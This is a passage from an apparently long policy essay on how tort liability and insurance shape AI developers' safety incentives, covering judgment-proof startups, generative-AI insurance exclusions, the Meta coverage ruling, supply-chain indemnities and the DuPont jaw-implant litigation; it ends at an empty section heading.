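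| Anthropic | Valuation of about $60 billion and annualised revenue of about $2 billion | Probably not, unless it could raise more money |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Annualised revenue from under $10 million to about $900 million | Probably not |

Trout's answers for the startups depend heavily on whether investors would rescue them. Victims couldn't force Musk to pay xAI's debts out of his own fortune, because shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. Investors would put more money into a company that owed $20 billion only if they expected its future profits to be worth more than that. An accident that did $20 billion of harm would probably scare away customers and reduce the company's value, so investors might not rescue even a company valued at $60 billion before the accident.

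The answer for Anthropic was out of date within about 15 months. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Damages of $20 billion would take about 15% of the remaining money. Character.AI moved in the opposite direction, from a valuation of $1 billion to bankruptcy. A law that treated developers differently based on a fixed list of rich and poor ones would soon misclassify some of them.

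Anthropic's $131 billion is also not all set aside for accidents. Mowshowitz reports that the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, six times what it has on hand. It expects to pay for much of this out of future revenue. If an accident cut off that revenue, suppliers would compete with victims for the remaining money. Anthropic can pay $20 billion while its business is healthy, but a serious accident could badly damage that business.

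Even in mid-2025, Trout concluded that a lack of assets wasn't the main reason developers might neglect safety. The richest could already pay, and competition for customers seemed to influence all developers more. Trout guessed that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

This guess is plausible, but if managers wouldn't change their behaviour to protect $80 billion, the threat of damages has little effect on them even when the developer can pay. A developer's assets limit how well liability can work, but they don't ensure that it works that well.

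### Harms that no developer could pay for

A $20 billion harm is small compared with the disasters that worry many AI researchers, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid. For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, and proposes that its competitors cover the shortfall.

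The table applies the judgment-proof model to harms of different sizes. It compares the startup, which has $250 million, to a developer that has Anthropic's $131 billion and could spend all of it on damages. It shows accident risk relative to the level that would minimise total cost to society.

| Harm | Share the startup could pay | Startup's accident risk | Share the rich developer could pay | Rich developer's accident risk |
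|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25% | 2 times the right level | 100% | Right level |
| $20 billion | 1.3% | 9 times | 100% | Right level |
| $125 billion | 0.2% | 22 times | 100% | Right level |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | 63 times | 13% | 2.8 times |
| $16 trillion | 0.002% | 250 times | 0.8% | 11 times |

The figures assume that safety spending reduces the risk of a pandemic along the same kind of curve as the risk of a software failure. Nobody knows whether it does, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact curve. The startup has no more reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster than a $1 billion one, since either would cost it $250 million. The rich developer has the right incentive for every accident it can pay for, but it treats the $16 trillion disaster as if it would do only $131 billion of harm.

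Large technology companies are in a similar position. In mid-2025 the stock market valued Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the low trillions of dollars each, far below the cost of another pandemic. A company that caused one would also lose much of its value before any court could sell it. Size therefore affects deterrence most for harms between about $100 million and $100 billion. It matters less for smaller harms, which many startups can pay for, and for the largest catastrophes, which leave every developer judgment-proof.

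The largest developers may also expect the government to rescue them, which a five-person startup can't count on. Trout notes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse, or to leave disaster victims without relief. If owners expect a rescue, they have less to lose than the company's assets suggest, and the fear of bankruptcy is less likely to make them careful.

Managers already have every personal reason to avoid their own deaths, and the threat of damages gives them no further reason to prevent human extinction. A lawsuit needs a surviving victim, a court and a company with money. If nobody survives, even a rich developer pays nothing, so its expected liability for that outcome is zero. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, which Friedman cites, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an event on the scale of human extinction.

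Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also help prevent extinction if the two have related causes. But this gives a developer reason to take only those precautions that cost less than the damages they would save it from smaller catastrophes. For example, a developer won't spend $15 million on a safeguard that would save it $10 million in expected damages, even if the safeguard would also make extinction less likely, unless courts add punitive damages or some other rule requires it.

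## Who can buy liability insurance, and what insurers do for safety

A startup with $250 million can't pay for an accident that does $1 billion of harm, but its insurer might. Liability insurance can therefore help compensate victims when a developer is judgment-proof, but it also creates moral hazard by moving the loss away from the company that could have prevented the accident. A developer that buys insurance may become more or less careful, depending on what the insurer demands in return and how much the developer would have lost without insurance.

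### What the policies pay for

No single type of policy covers every harm an AI system might cause. General liability insurance pays for injuries, property damage and a few other wrongs such as defamation. Technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover, pays when a product or service fails and costs a customer money. Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and hacking. The table shows which type of policy would usually cover some AI harms.

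| Harm | Policy most likely to respond | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A user's suicide after talking to a chatbot | General liability | The insurer argues that the harm was no accident |
| A false statement that damages someone's reputation | General liability | An exclusion for generative AI |
| An agent that deletes a customer's records | Technology errors and omissions | A limit below the customer's loss |
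| The theft of users' conversations | Cyber | A limit below the total loss |

Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. In many cyber and errors-and-omissions policies, legal fees count towards that limit. If a startup has a $5 million limit and spends $3 million of it on its defence, only $2 million of cover is left for the victim.

General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victim sues years later. Errors-and-omissions and cyber policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If an insurer refuses to renew such a policy, the developer can lose cover for models it released long ago, unless it pays for an extension.

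A general liability insurer normally also has a duty to defend, which means it pays for the developer's lawyers. Insurers handle many lawsuits, so a startup facing its first one gains the help of an experienced litigant. In the contest model, an accident that does harm H costs an inexperienced startup 0.94H. If an insurer can defend the case as cheaply as a large developer could, the total cost falls to 0.44H, and the claimant's expected gain from suing drops from 0.56H to 0.06H. Insurance can therefore give a small developer the litigation power of a large one, but it also makes the developer worth suing, because a claimant who wins can collect.

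### How cover changes care

Suppose, in the care model, that an accident does 1,000 of harm (amounts are in millions of dollars) and an insurer covers all of it. If the premium is the same however careful the developer is, the developer loses nothing in an accident, so it spends nothing on care and the chance of an accident rises to 10%. If the premium instead equals the expected harm, p(x) × 1,000, the developer pays for any extra risk through its premium. It then spends 9 on care, just as it would if it had to pay the damages itself.

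Most insurers will fall somewhere in between. Let θ be the share of any change in expected harm that the insurer passes on in the premium. If θ is 0.5, a round of testing that cuts expected harm by 2 lowers the premium by 1. The developer minimises

x + θ × p(x) × H + a fixed charge,

so it behaves as if its expected liability were θH. The table compares a fully insured developer with an uninsured startup that has 250 and spends 4 on care, and with an uninsured large developer that could pay the full 1,000 and spends 9.

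| Share of risk passed on, θ | Care with full cover | Accident probability | Change for the startup | Change for the large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | Less careful | Less careful |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.2% | Less careful | Less careful |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2% | None | Less careful |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.4% | More careful | Less careful |
| 1 | 9 | 1% | More careful | None |

Full cover makes a developer more careful only if θ is greater than the share of the harm that the developer could have paid without insurance. For the startup that share is a quarter, so even a crude premium helps. For a developer that could pay in full, even the best possible premium only preserves the care it would have taken uninsured. This assumes that the developer judges its risks correctly and acts on them. An insurer that knew more about accidents than the developer, or that made inattentive managers think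 about them, could improve the developer's care beyond that level.

The startup has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. Even with an accurate premium, full cover would raise its total expected cost from 9 to 19, and the extra 10 would benefit victims who would otherwise go unpaid. The startup will therefore buy full cover only if a law, a customer or an investor requires it. Texas had to force small oil drillers to insure for much the same reason.

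An insurer that can't tell how careful a developer is can still use a deductible to leave part of the loss with the developer. If the startup has to pay the first 250 of any claim, it stands to lose as much as before and still spends 4 on care, but victims can now collect the other 750 from the insurer. The same deductible would cut the large developer's exposure from 1,000 to 250 and its spending on care from 9 to 4. A deductible big enough to keep the large developer as careful as before would leave the policy covering almost nothing.

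According to Trout, insurers can also inspect a company's practices, require particular precautions, refuse to insure it, or investigate claims and withhold payment if the company broke the policy's terms. Withholding payment disciplines a rich developer, which then has to pay the victim itself. But if the developer is too poor to pay in full, the victim bears much of the loss.

### The new exclusions for generative AI

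Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. Insurers paid AI-related losses under general liability, professional and cyber policies because the wording didn't exclude them (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". An insurer that covers a risk silently hasn't priced it, so θ is close to zero. A developer with silent cover would have paid roughly the same premium whether it tested its model thoroughly or not at all.

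In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including defamation and similar wrongs. CG 40 48 removes cover only for those wrongs. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate cover for harm done by a company's products or completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

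CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. For a company whose only product is a chatbot, the exclusion would rule out coverage for nearly every injury claim it is likely to face. Other cases are less clear. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire production run of defective parts. The system generates no text or images, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response. Lyons expects disputes over the scope of the exclusions.

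Some policies may not contain one of these forms yet. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler in August 2026 that she had seen more and more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use them. She expected adoption to follow soon, which implies that much of it hadn't happened yet. A filing also lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require the insurer to put it in every policy.

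Insurers are nervous because one fault in a product like the vision system can produce thousands of identical claims, and they have few past losses from which to estimate how often this will happen. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small developers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects about 10 claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the developers build on the same foundation model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve if the developers fail together.

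When an insurer excludes a loss, a large developer has to bear it, which should make the developer more careful if its old premium ignored risk. A startup that loses full cover goes back to treating a $1 billion accident as a $250 million one. That may make it more or less careful, depending on how well the insurer had priced the risk, but its victims are certainly worse off.

Developers may eventually be able to buy separate cover for the AI risks that ordinary policies exclude. Lyons compares silent AI to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They added exclusions, and a large market in dedicated cyber policies developed. Specialist AI insurers already exist, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. A dedicated policy should be better for safety than silent cover,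 since an insurer that sells only AI cover has to assess each customer's risk. But correlated failures still limit how much cover it can safely sell.

### The ruling against Meta

A company can also lose cover even if its policy has no AI exclusion, as Meta did. On February 27, 2026, Delaware judge Sheldon Rennie ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence against thousands of lawsuits that accuse Facebook and Instagram of harming children. The suits "alleged only intentional conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026), and so described no event that would trigger the policies.

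General liability policies cover accidents. Meta argued that the harm was accidental because it had never intended to cause addiction or depression, even though its design choices were deliberate. The insurers replied that intending the act was enough to rule out an accident. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) sets out the test that Rennie applied under California law. He first asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct. They didn't, because they described features that Meta had designed to keep users engaged. He then asked whether they alleged an additional, unexpected and independent event that could have caused the harm. He found none, because addiction was a foreseeable result of designing a platform to hold children's attention.

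Rennie applied this reasoning even to claims against Meta for negligence alone. Critics say this defeats policyholders' reasonable expectations, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (2026). They have a point, since every product contains deliberate design choices. If a foreseeable injury from such a choice is never an accident, liability insurance would not cover many of the negligence claims companies buy it for.

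The decision covers only legal costs and leaves open whether the insurers must contribute to damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* notes that the ruling reflects one court's view of California law, and another court may soon take a different one. Google has won the right to argue for its own social media insurance coverage in California, before a different judge from the one who ruled against Meta, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*.

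Many suits against AI developers resemble the ones against Meta. Families accuse chatbot companies of designing products that keep vulnerable people talking, and an insurer could describe this as a deliberate business choice with foreseeable results. *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) explains that claimants sue over product design partly because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Suing over design gets claimants around that protection, but it may also leave the defendant without insurance for the claim. A worm escaping from a test environment looks much more like the unexpected event that Rennie couldn't find in the complaints against Meta.

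Losing defence cover should make a rich company somewhat more careful, since it has to pay its own legal bills after an accident. The same ruling could leave a startup to defend itself without the insurer's lawyers or money, and it might have to fight the insurer at the same time. Hartford sued Meta in November 2024, and Rennie decided the case nearly 16 months later, on the principle that an insurer with no duty to defend is entitled to withdraw promptly.

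The ruling also gives claimants reason to word their complaints differently depending on whether the defendant can pay without insurance. Someone suing a startup wants the insurer to pay, and so should avoid accusing the startup of anything deliberate. Meta can pay damages itself, so a claimant can accuse it of deliberately addicting children without worrying about insurance. If other courts follow Rennie, careful wording may not preserve insurance coverage for a claim against a small developer.

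Some of the policies in the dispute date from when Facebook and Instagram were startups. According to Insurance Business' *Meta's insurers win child harm defense battle in Delaware court*, Hartford insured "The Face Book, Inc." from 2004 to 2007, and a sister company insured Instagram in 2011 and 2012. An insurer that sells a small policy to a startup may be asked, twenty years later, to help defend one of the richest companies in the world. This gives insurers a good reason to be wary of AI startups, whose products can spread just as fast.

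### What small and large developers can buy

A small developer may need insurance to win customers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a startup with six months of cash cannot rely much on the startup's promise to pay damages, so it may ask for proof of insurance. The startup then has reason to buy the cheapest policy the hospital will accept. A $5 million policy might satisfy the hospital but would hardly affect how the startup prepares for a $1 billion accident, because the accident would still bankrupt it.

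Such policies usually last a year. At renewal, the insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion such as CG 40 47, or decline to continue. If it bases that decision on the startup's safety record, the threat of losing both the policy and the customers who require it could encourage care more than any likely discount. But if an insurer leaves the market because it distrusts AI in general, even a startup that tests carefully loses its policy and may lose those customers too.

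A large developer has less need for an insurer's money because it can pay for most accidents itself, which is called self-insurance. It bears the whole loss, so it keeps the full incentive to prevent accidents. Trout explains that large companies still buy policies partly for the services that come with them, such as claims management and advice on preventing losses.

A company can also set up a captive, an insurer that it owns. A pure captive insures only its owner, so the risk stays within the corporate group. It can still help victims if the owner locks money away in it for claims instead of spending that money on computing. But a captive is unlikely to refuse its owner cover or order it to delay a release. The owner's incentive to take care is the same as with self-insurance, and depends on how much the whole group could lose.

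Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also says that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

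Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It is consistent with Trout's estimate that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. It also identifies shortages of both capacity and expertise among insurers. More capital would increase capacity but not expertise, and an insurer that doesn't understand the risk can't set a premium that rewards care.

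Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which had nothing to do with physical safety, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers may have paid most of the bill or none of it. Their share matters for deterrence because if they paid 90%, the largest known settlement by an AI developer cost Anthropic only $150 million before any increase in its premiums.

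The press has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to pay legal claims. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so most of the $131 billion it holds must have come from investors. An uninsured $20 billion payment would therefore have to come largely from investors' money. Neither the reports nor this calculation establishes that either company has set up a fund for claims. For safety, it makes little difference whether the money came from investors or customers, as long as the developer loses it when an accident happens.

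### Whether insurers could act as safety regulators

Trout argues that insurance could reduce harm from accidents as well as pay for it. Insurers have at various times enforced private safety codes, audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect if such work reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. The potential is greatest where other incentives for safety are weakest, which for AI means catastrophes whose victims have no dealings with the developer. It is smaller for everyday product faults, because developers already lose customers over those.

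Trout doesn't expect this to happen on its own, and proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to buy insurance for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only itself. Trout prefers this to a broad mandate that would require shallow cover from everyone and let companies choose how to meet the requirement.

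A mutual insurer with a few members could address problems that no single developer has enough reason to solve. Suppose a safety method costs 30 to develop and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by 10. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would avoid 50 in expected losses. The insurer could also require the same precautions of every member. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, and that risk would be smaller if its rivals had to wait as well. Because members would bear each other's losses, they would also have a reason to report a reckless competitor.

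Trout's job is a reason to read the proposal critically, since a legal duty to buy specialised AI insurance could create business for specialised AI insurers. The paper discloses the job and states that the company didn't fund the research. The proposal could also hurt Trout's employer, because a mutual with a monopoly might shut it out of the largest accounts.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. They draw lessons from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which Trout cites. Schwarcz had already questioned regulation by insurance in a 2022 article with Kenneth Abraham. Trout summarises the sceptics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged customers to meet requirements superficially or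 hide information rather than prevent harm.

AI insurance seems to be following the path of cyber insurance, which went from silent cover (policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded the risk) to exclusions and then to a large specialist market. The comparison is sobering because that market's growth doesn't show that its customers became safer. A security questionnaire can lower a company's premium without making the company harder to attack. In the care model, the insurer would then reward spending on forms instead of on care (x), and the accident probability wouldn't change.

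Trout's monopoly would remove two of the problems the sceptics raise, since a sole insurer has no rivals to undercut or coordinate with. It would have less reason to price accurately, though, because members who disliked their premiums couldn't leave. A monopoly also wouldn't stop developers from hiding information. An engineer who records a dangerous flaw might both raise the company's premium and help a future claimant. If the members control the mutual, they may all prefer lenient inspections, particularly when each believes its own model is safe.

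The doubts about cyber insurance apply most strongly to small developers. If an annual premium is 1% of the policy's limit, a startup with $5 million of cover pays $50,000. That wouldn't buy a serious examination of its model, so the insurer will probably rely on a questionnaire. A developer with $20 billion of cover pays $200 million a year, which is enough for a permanent team of testers. But Anthropic's own money already gives it the right incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident. The startup needs the extra incentive far more but would get the cheaper inspection.

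Crude pricing may be good enough for some of those startups. A startup that could pay for only 1% of the harm from an accident would become more careful if its premium reflected 2% of the change in risk, provided the policy covered all the harm. The Texas mandate worked on small companies, but their risks were far more familiar than an AI model's. Requiring small developers to buy insurance is most likely to improve safety where accidents are common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to cover. Trout's mutual is better suited to the few developers that could cause a disaster too rare to price from past claims.

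Even for those developers, insurance's effect on safety depends on how the policy is designed. Suppose Anthropic bought $20 billion of cover that paid from the first dollar, and the premium reflected only half of any change in risk. Anthropic would treat a $20 billion accident as a $10 billion one, and on the model's curve its accident risk would be about 1.4 times the right level. Cover that paid only after Anthropic had spent $131 billion of its own money would avoid this problem. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, such a policy, if accurately priced, would lower the risk from 2.8 times the right level to 2.6 times. The improvement is small because $20 billion is only 2% of the harm.

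## Which firm in the supply chain is sued and which one pays

A startup that can't pay for an accident often builds its product on a model trained by a much richer company. A victim may be able to sue either company, and the contract between the two companies may require one to reimburse the other. The company that finally pays may not be the one that could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

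Two companies might contribute to a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a clinic. A large developer trains a foundation model and charges for access to it. A startup fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical conversations and sells the result to the clinic. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, so the startup is downstream and the large developer is upstream.

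Either company can make the chatbot dangerous. The startup might accidentally weaken the model's safety training or give it abilities the upstream developer never tested, and may know too little about the model to notice. The upstream developer can't foresee every change its customers will make.

### Why claims move towards the model's developer

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, argues that claims will move up the supply chain to model developers and large cloud companies when the firms that make applications cannot pay a judgment. It cites a RAND analysis that found injured people and their lawyers more likely to pursue wealthy defendants. The families who sued Character.AI also named Google as a defendant.

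A rich defendant also attracts weaker claims. Suppose a case costs $1 million to bring and has a 5% chance of success. It is worth bringing only if the claimant could collect more than $20 million. Against a startup with $5 million, the chance of success would have to be above 20%. The memo describes a similar pattern in securities law. After companies had to disclose what they paid to insure their directors and officers, courts dismissed a larger share of suits, which suggests that disclosing the insurance attracted weaker suits.

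How much the developer pays also depends on how a state divides damages among defendants. Suppose the clinic's chatbot causes a patient $10 million in harm, and a jury puts 80% of the fault on the startup and 20% on the developer. The startup has only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from either company, so if the startup pays its $2 million, the developer pays the remaining $8 million. If each company owes only its own share, the developer pays $2 million, the startup pays the $2 million it has, and the patient never receives the other $6 million.

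In this example, joint liability quadruples the developer's incentive to prevent the accident, including by choosing its customers carefully. The patient must still show that the developer was at fault, because wealth alone doesn't make a company liable.

### What contracts can move

After paying the patient, the developer may try to recover the money from the startup under an indemnity, a promise in many contracts that one party will cover the other's legal losses. But if the startup has already paid its $2 million to the patient, it has nothing left to pay the developer. An indemnity from a poor customer therefore does little to reduce a rich supplier's expected liability for a large accident.

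A liability cap limits what the startup can recover from the developer. Suppose their contract caps the developer's liability at the $100,000 the startup paid in fees last year. If the patient sues only the startup, the startup can recover at most $100,000 from the developer, even if a flaw in the model caused the accident. Like a disclaimer, the cap doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the developer for the full harm. Similarly, an arbitration clause keeps the startup's dispute with the developer out of court, but it usually doesn't prevent the patient from suing the developer there.

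Liability caps and arbitration clauses therefore weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety most when its customers suffer the loss, as when an agent deletes their records. They matter less when an outsider is hurt, provided the outsider can afford to sue the developer.

An indemnity is worth much more when a rich company gives it to a poor one. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, quotes Anthropic's promise to indemnify its paying business customers. Consumers instead indemnify Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*, which counts similar clauses on 233 of the 352 platforms ConductAtlas follows. The table also includes terms from two cloud companies, Snowflake and Fastly, that ConductAtlas lists for comparison.

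| Contract | Who covers whom | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Anthropic covers the customer | Claims that authorised paid use or its output infringes intellectual property |
| Anthropic, consumers | The user covers Anthropic | Losses from the user's actual or alleged breach of the terms |
| Snowflake | The customer covers Snowflake | Intellectual property claims over the customer's data or improper use |
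| Fastly | The customer covers Fastly | Claims arising from the customer's use of the service |

Under Anthropic's clause for businesses, Anthropic could have to cover the cost of a publisher's copyright suit against the startup, but not a patient's injury suit. The consumer clause probably brings in little money, since few individuals could pay for a serious accident, but it may still discourage users from suing.

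Sellers reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities. An uncapped indemnity can shift a loss of any size from a startup to Anthropic, as long as Anthropic can pay. If these indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, as the clause for businesses does, they give Anthropic more reason to check its training data but no more reason to prevent injuries.

Agents make it harder to predict which contract will apply, because one task may involve several companies' tools. In its terms for schools, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for third-party features. But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company has warned investors that it could face large claims if agents cause harm while acting for users, and that its contracts may not protect it.

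### DuPont and the jaw implants

American makers of medical implants lost many of their suppliers in the 1990s because claimants had sued a company with enough money to pay them. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) traces the problem to Vitek, the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. Regulators approved Vitek's implant in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants were breaking apart and patients were losing bone. Patients sued, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

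Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

DuPont had long told implant makers that it didn't make its materials for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. The law also seemed to protect DuPont, because the supplier of a general-purpose material usually isn't liable unless the material itself is defective. But DuPont would still have to pay for a trial, even if this protection helped it win.

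DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, as patients sued over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

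Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model of a supplier that sells to implant makers and to much larger industries. The most that any implant maker would pay for a unit is 1, and at a price of p the supplier sells 1 − p units. Each unit also brings an expected legal loss of l. The supplier chooses the price that maximises

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is p = (1 + l)/2, and earns (1 − l)²/4. Without legal risk, it charges 0.5 and earns 0.25. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75, sells half as much and earns 0.06. Once l reaches 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover the risk, so the supplier leaves. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times what it had earned from jaw implants.

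To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They searched the patents for terms from the regulator's list of implants, and treated a technical category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents matched. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could have discouraged inventors directly.

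After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before then, and the gap grew as more suppliers left. US companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants would have affected both US and foreign companies, so it can't explain the whole decline. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reports a large fall.

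The suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't change significantly, even at DuPont, because implants made up a tiny share of their sales. DuPont was sued, but innovation fell more at the implant makers that depended on its materials.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered relative to other devices four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this comparison only as an illustration, so the recovery is weaker evidence of the law's effect than the earlier fall in patenting is of the lawsuits' effect.

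The study measures inventions rather than injuries. Some of the lost inventions might have made implants safer, and others might have failed like Vitek's. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the cost of any device failures that the suppliers' withdrawal prevented.

Lawsuits don't always affect a whole industry in this way. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied leading medical device companies. They found that when claimants sued over a type of device, the defendants and other companies selling that type introduced fewer new products, but the decline didn't spread to other types. Lawsuits may do wider damage when they threaten a supplier that many companies share.

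AI companies share suppliers too. Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper names AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw, because its harms are hard to predict and many of its innovators are small companies that could go bankrupt. But DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer except refuse to sell the polymer, whereas a model's developer can improve the model. Selling access may also be the developer's main business, so it is unlikely to stop altogether. It might instead ban uses that bring in little money and many lawsuits, such as companion apps for children.

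### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

A developer that keeps selling can charge customers for the risk. Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several competing companies that use its AI, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty. In the basic version of the model, the provider bears none of these costs.

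The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect, n, and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much data of its own to add, k, before choosing how much to sell. Its total safety level is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than its own. The agency's accident costs are proportional to

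b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where b measures how costly unsafe behaviour is, and β how quickly extra data reduce that cost.

Each agency has a safety level beyond which collecting more data would cost it more than it would save, and it adds enough data to the provider's contribution to reach that level. Suppose the level is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 25 units of data, they count as 5 toward that level, and each agency adds 5. If the provider collects 9, they count as 3, and each agency adds 7. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, but with ten agencies, the agencies collect 20 more units in the second case while the provider collects only 16 fewer.

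The provider may still choose to collect 9 units, because it has to share the gain with its customers. If each unit costs 1 no matter who collects it, and the provider can charge the agencies 60% of what it saves them, collecting 25 units instead of 9 would cost it 16 more but raise its fee income by only 12. This assumes flat subscription fees. Fees that rise with use make the problem worse, because a dollar of fees then costs an agency more than a dollar by also putting it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

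When the provider invests too little in this example, the chatbots are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. Underinvestment can lead to more accidents if the agencies wouldn't add any data themselves, because the chatbots' safety then depends on the provider's data.

Agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. Agencies may still spend too little for society, since Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

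Making the provider liable may change only the fees. If a law moves half of each agency's accident costs to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety stays the same. New liability that increases the companies' total accident costs usually raises safety. But it can lower safety if training can't reduce most of the added cost, because the business then shrinks and safety spending brings a smaller return.

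The result for moving existing liability assumes the agencies could have paid. Suppose they could pay for only a quarter of the harm, and a law makes the provider pay the rest. The companies' combined cost of unsafe behaviour then quadruples. If β is 1 and the law doesn't shrink the business much, the agencies' preferred safety level doubles and accidents halve. Making a rich supplier liable therefore improves safety most when its customers are judgment-proof.

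Tsoy assumes that a liable provider bargains with each agency over the agency's safety spending as well as the fee, much as the remaining polymer suppliers insisted on insurance. A provider with thousands of small customers on standard terms would find this difficult. It could raise everyone's fees, but careful customers would then pay for careless ones.

These results don't extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy's model leaves out. Slightly higher fees can pay for frequent small losses, but not for a disaster that bankrupts both the provider and its customers.

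### When anyone can download the model

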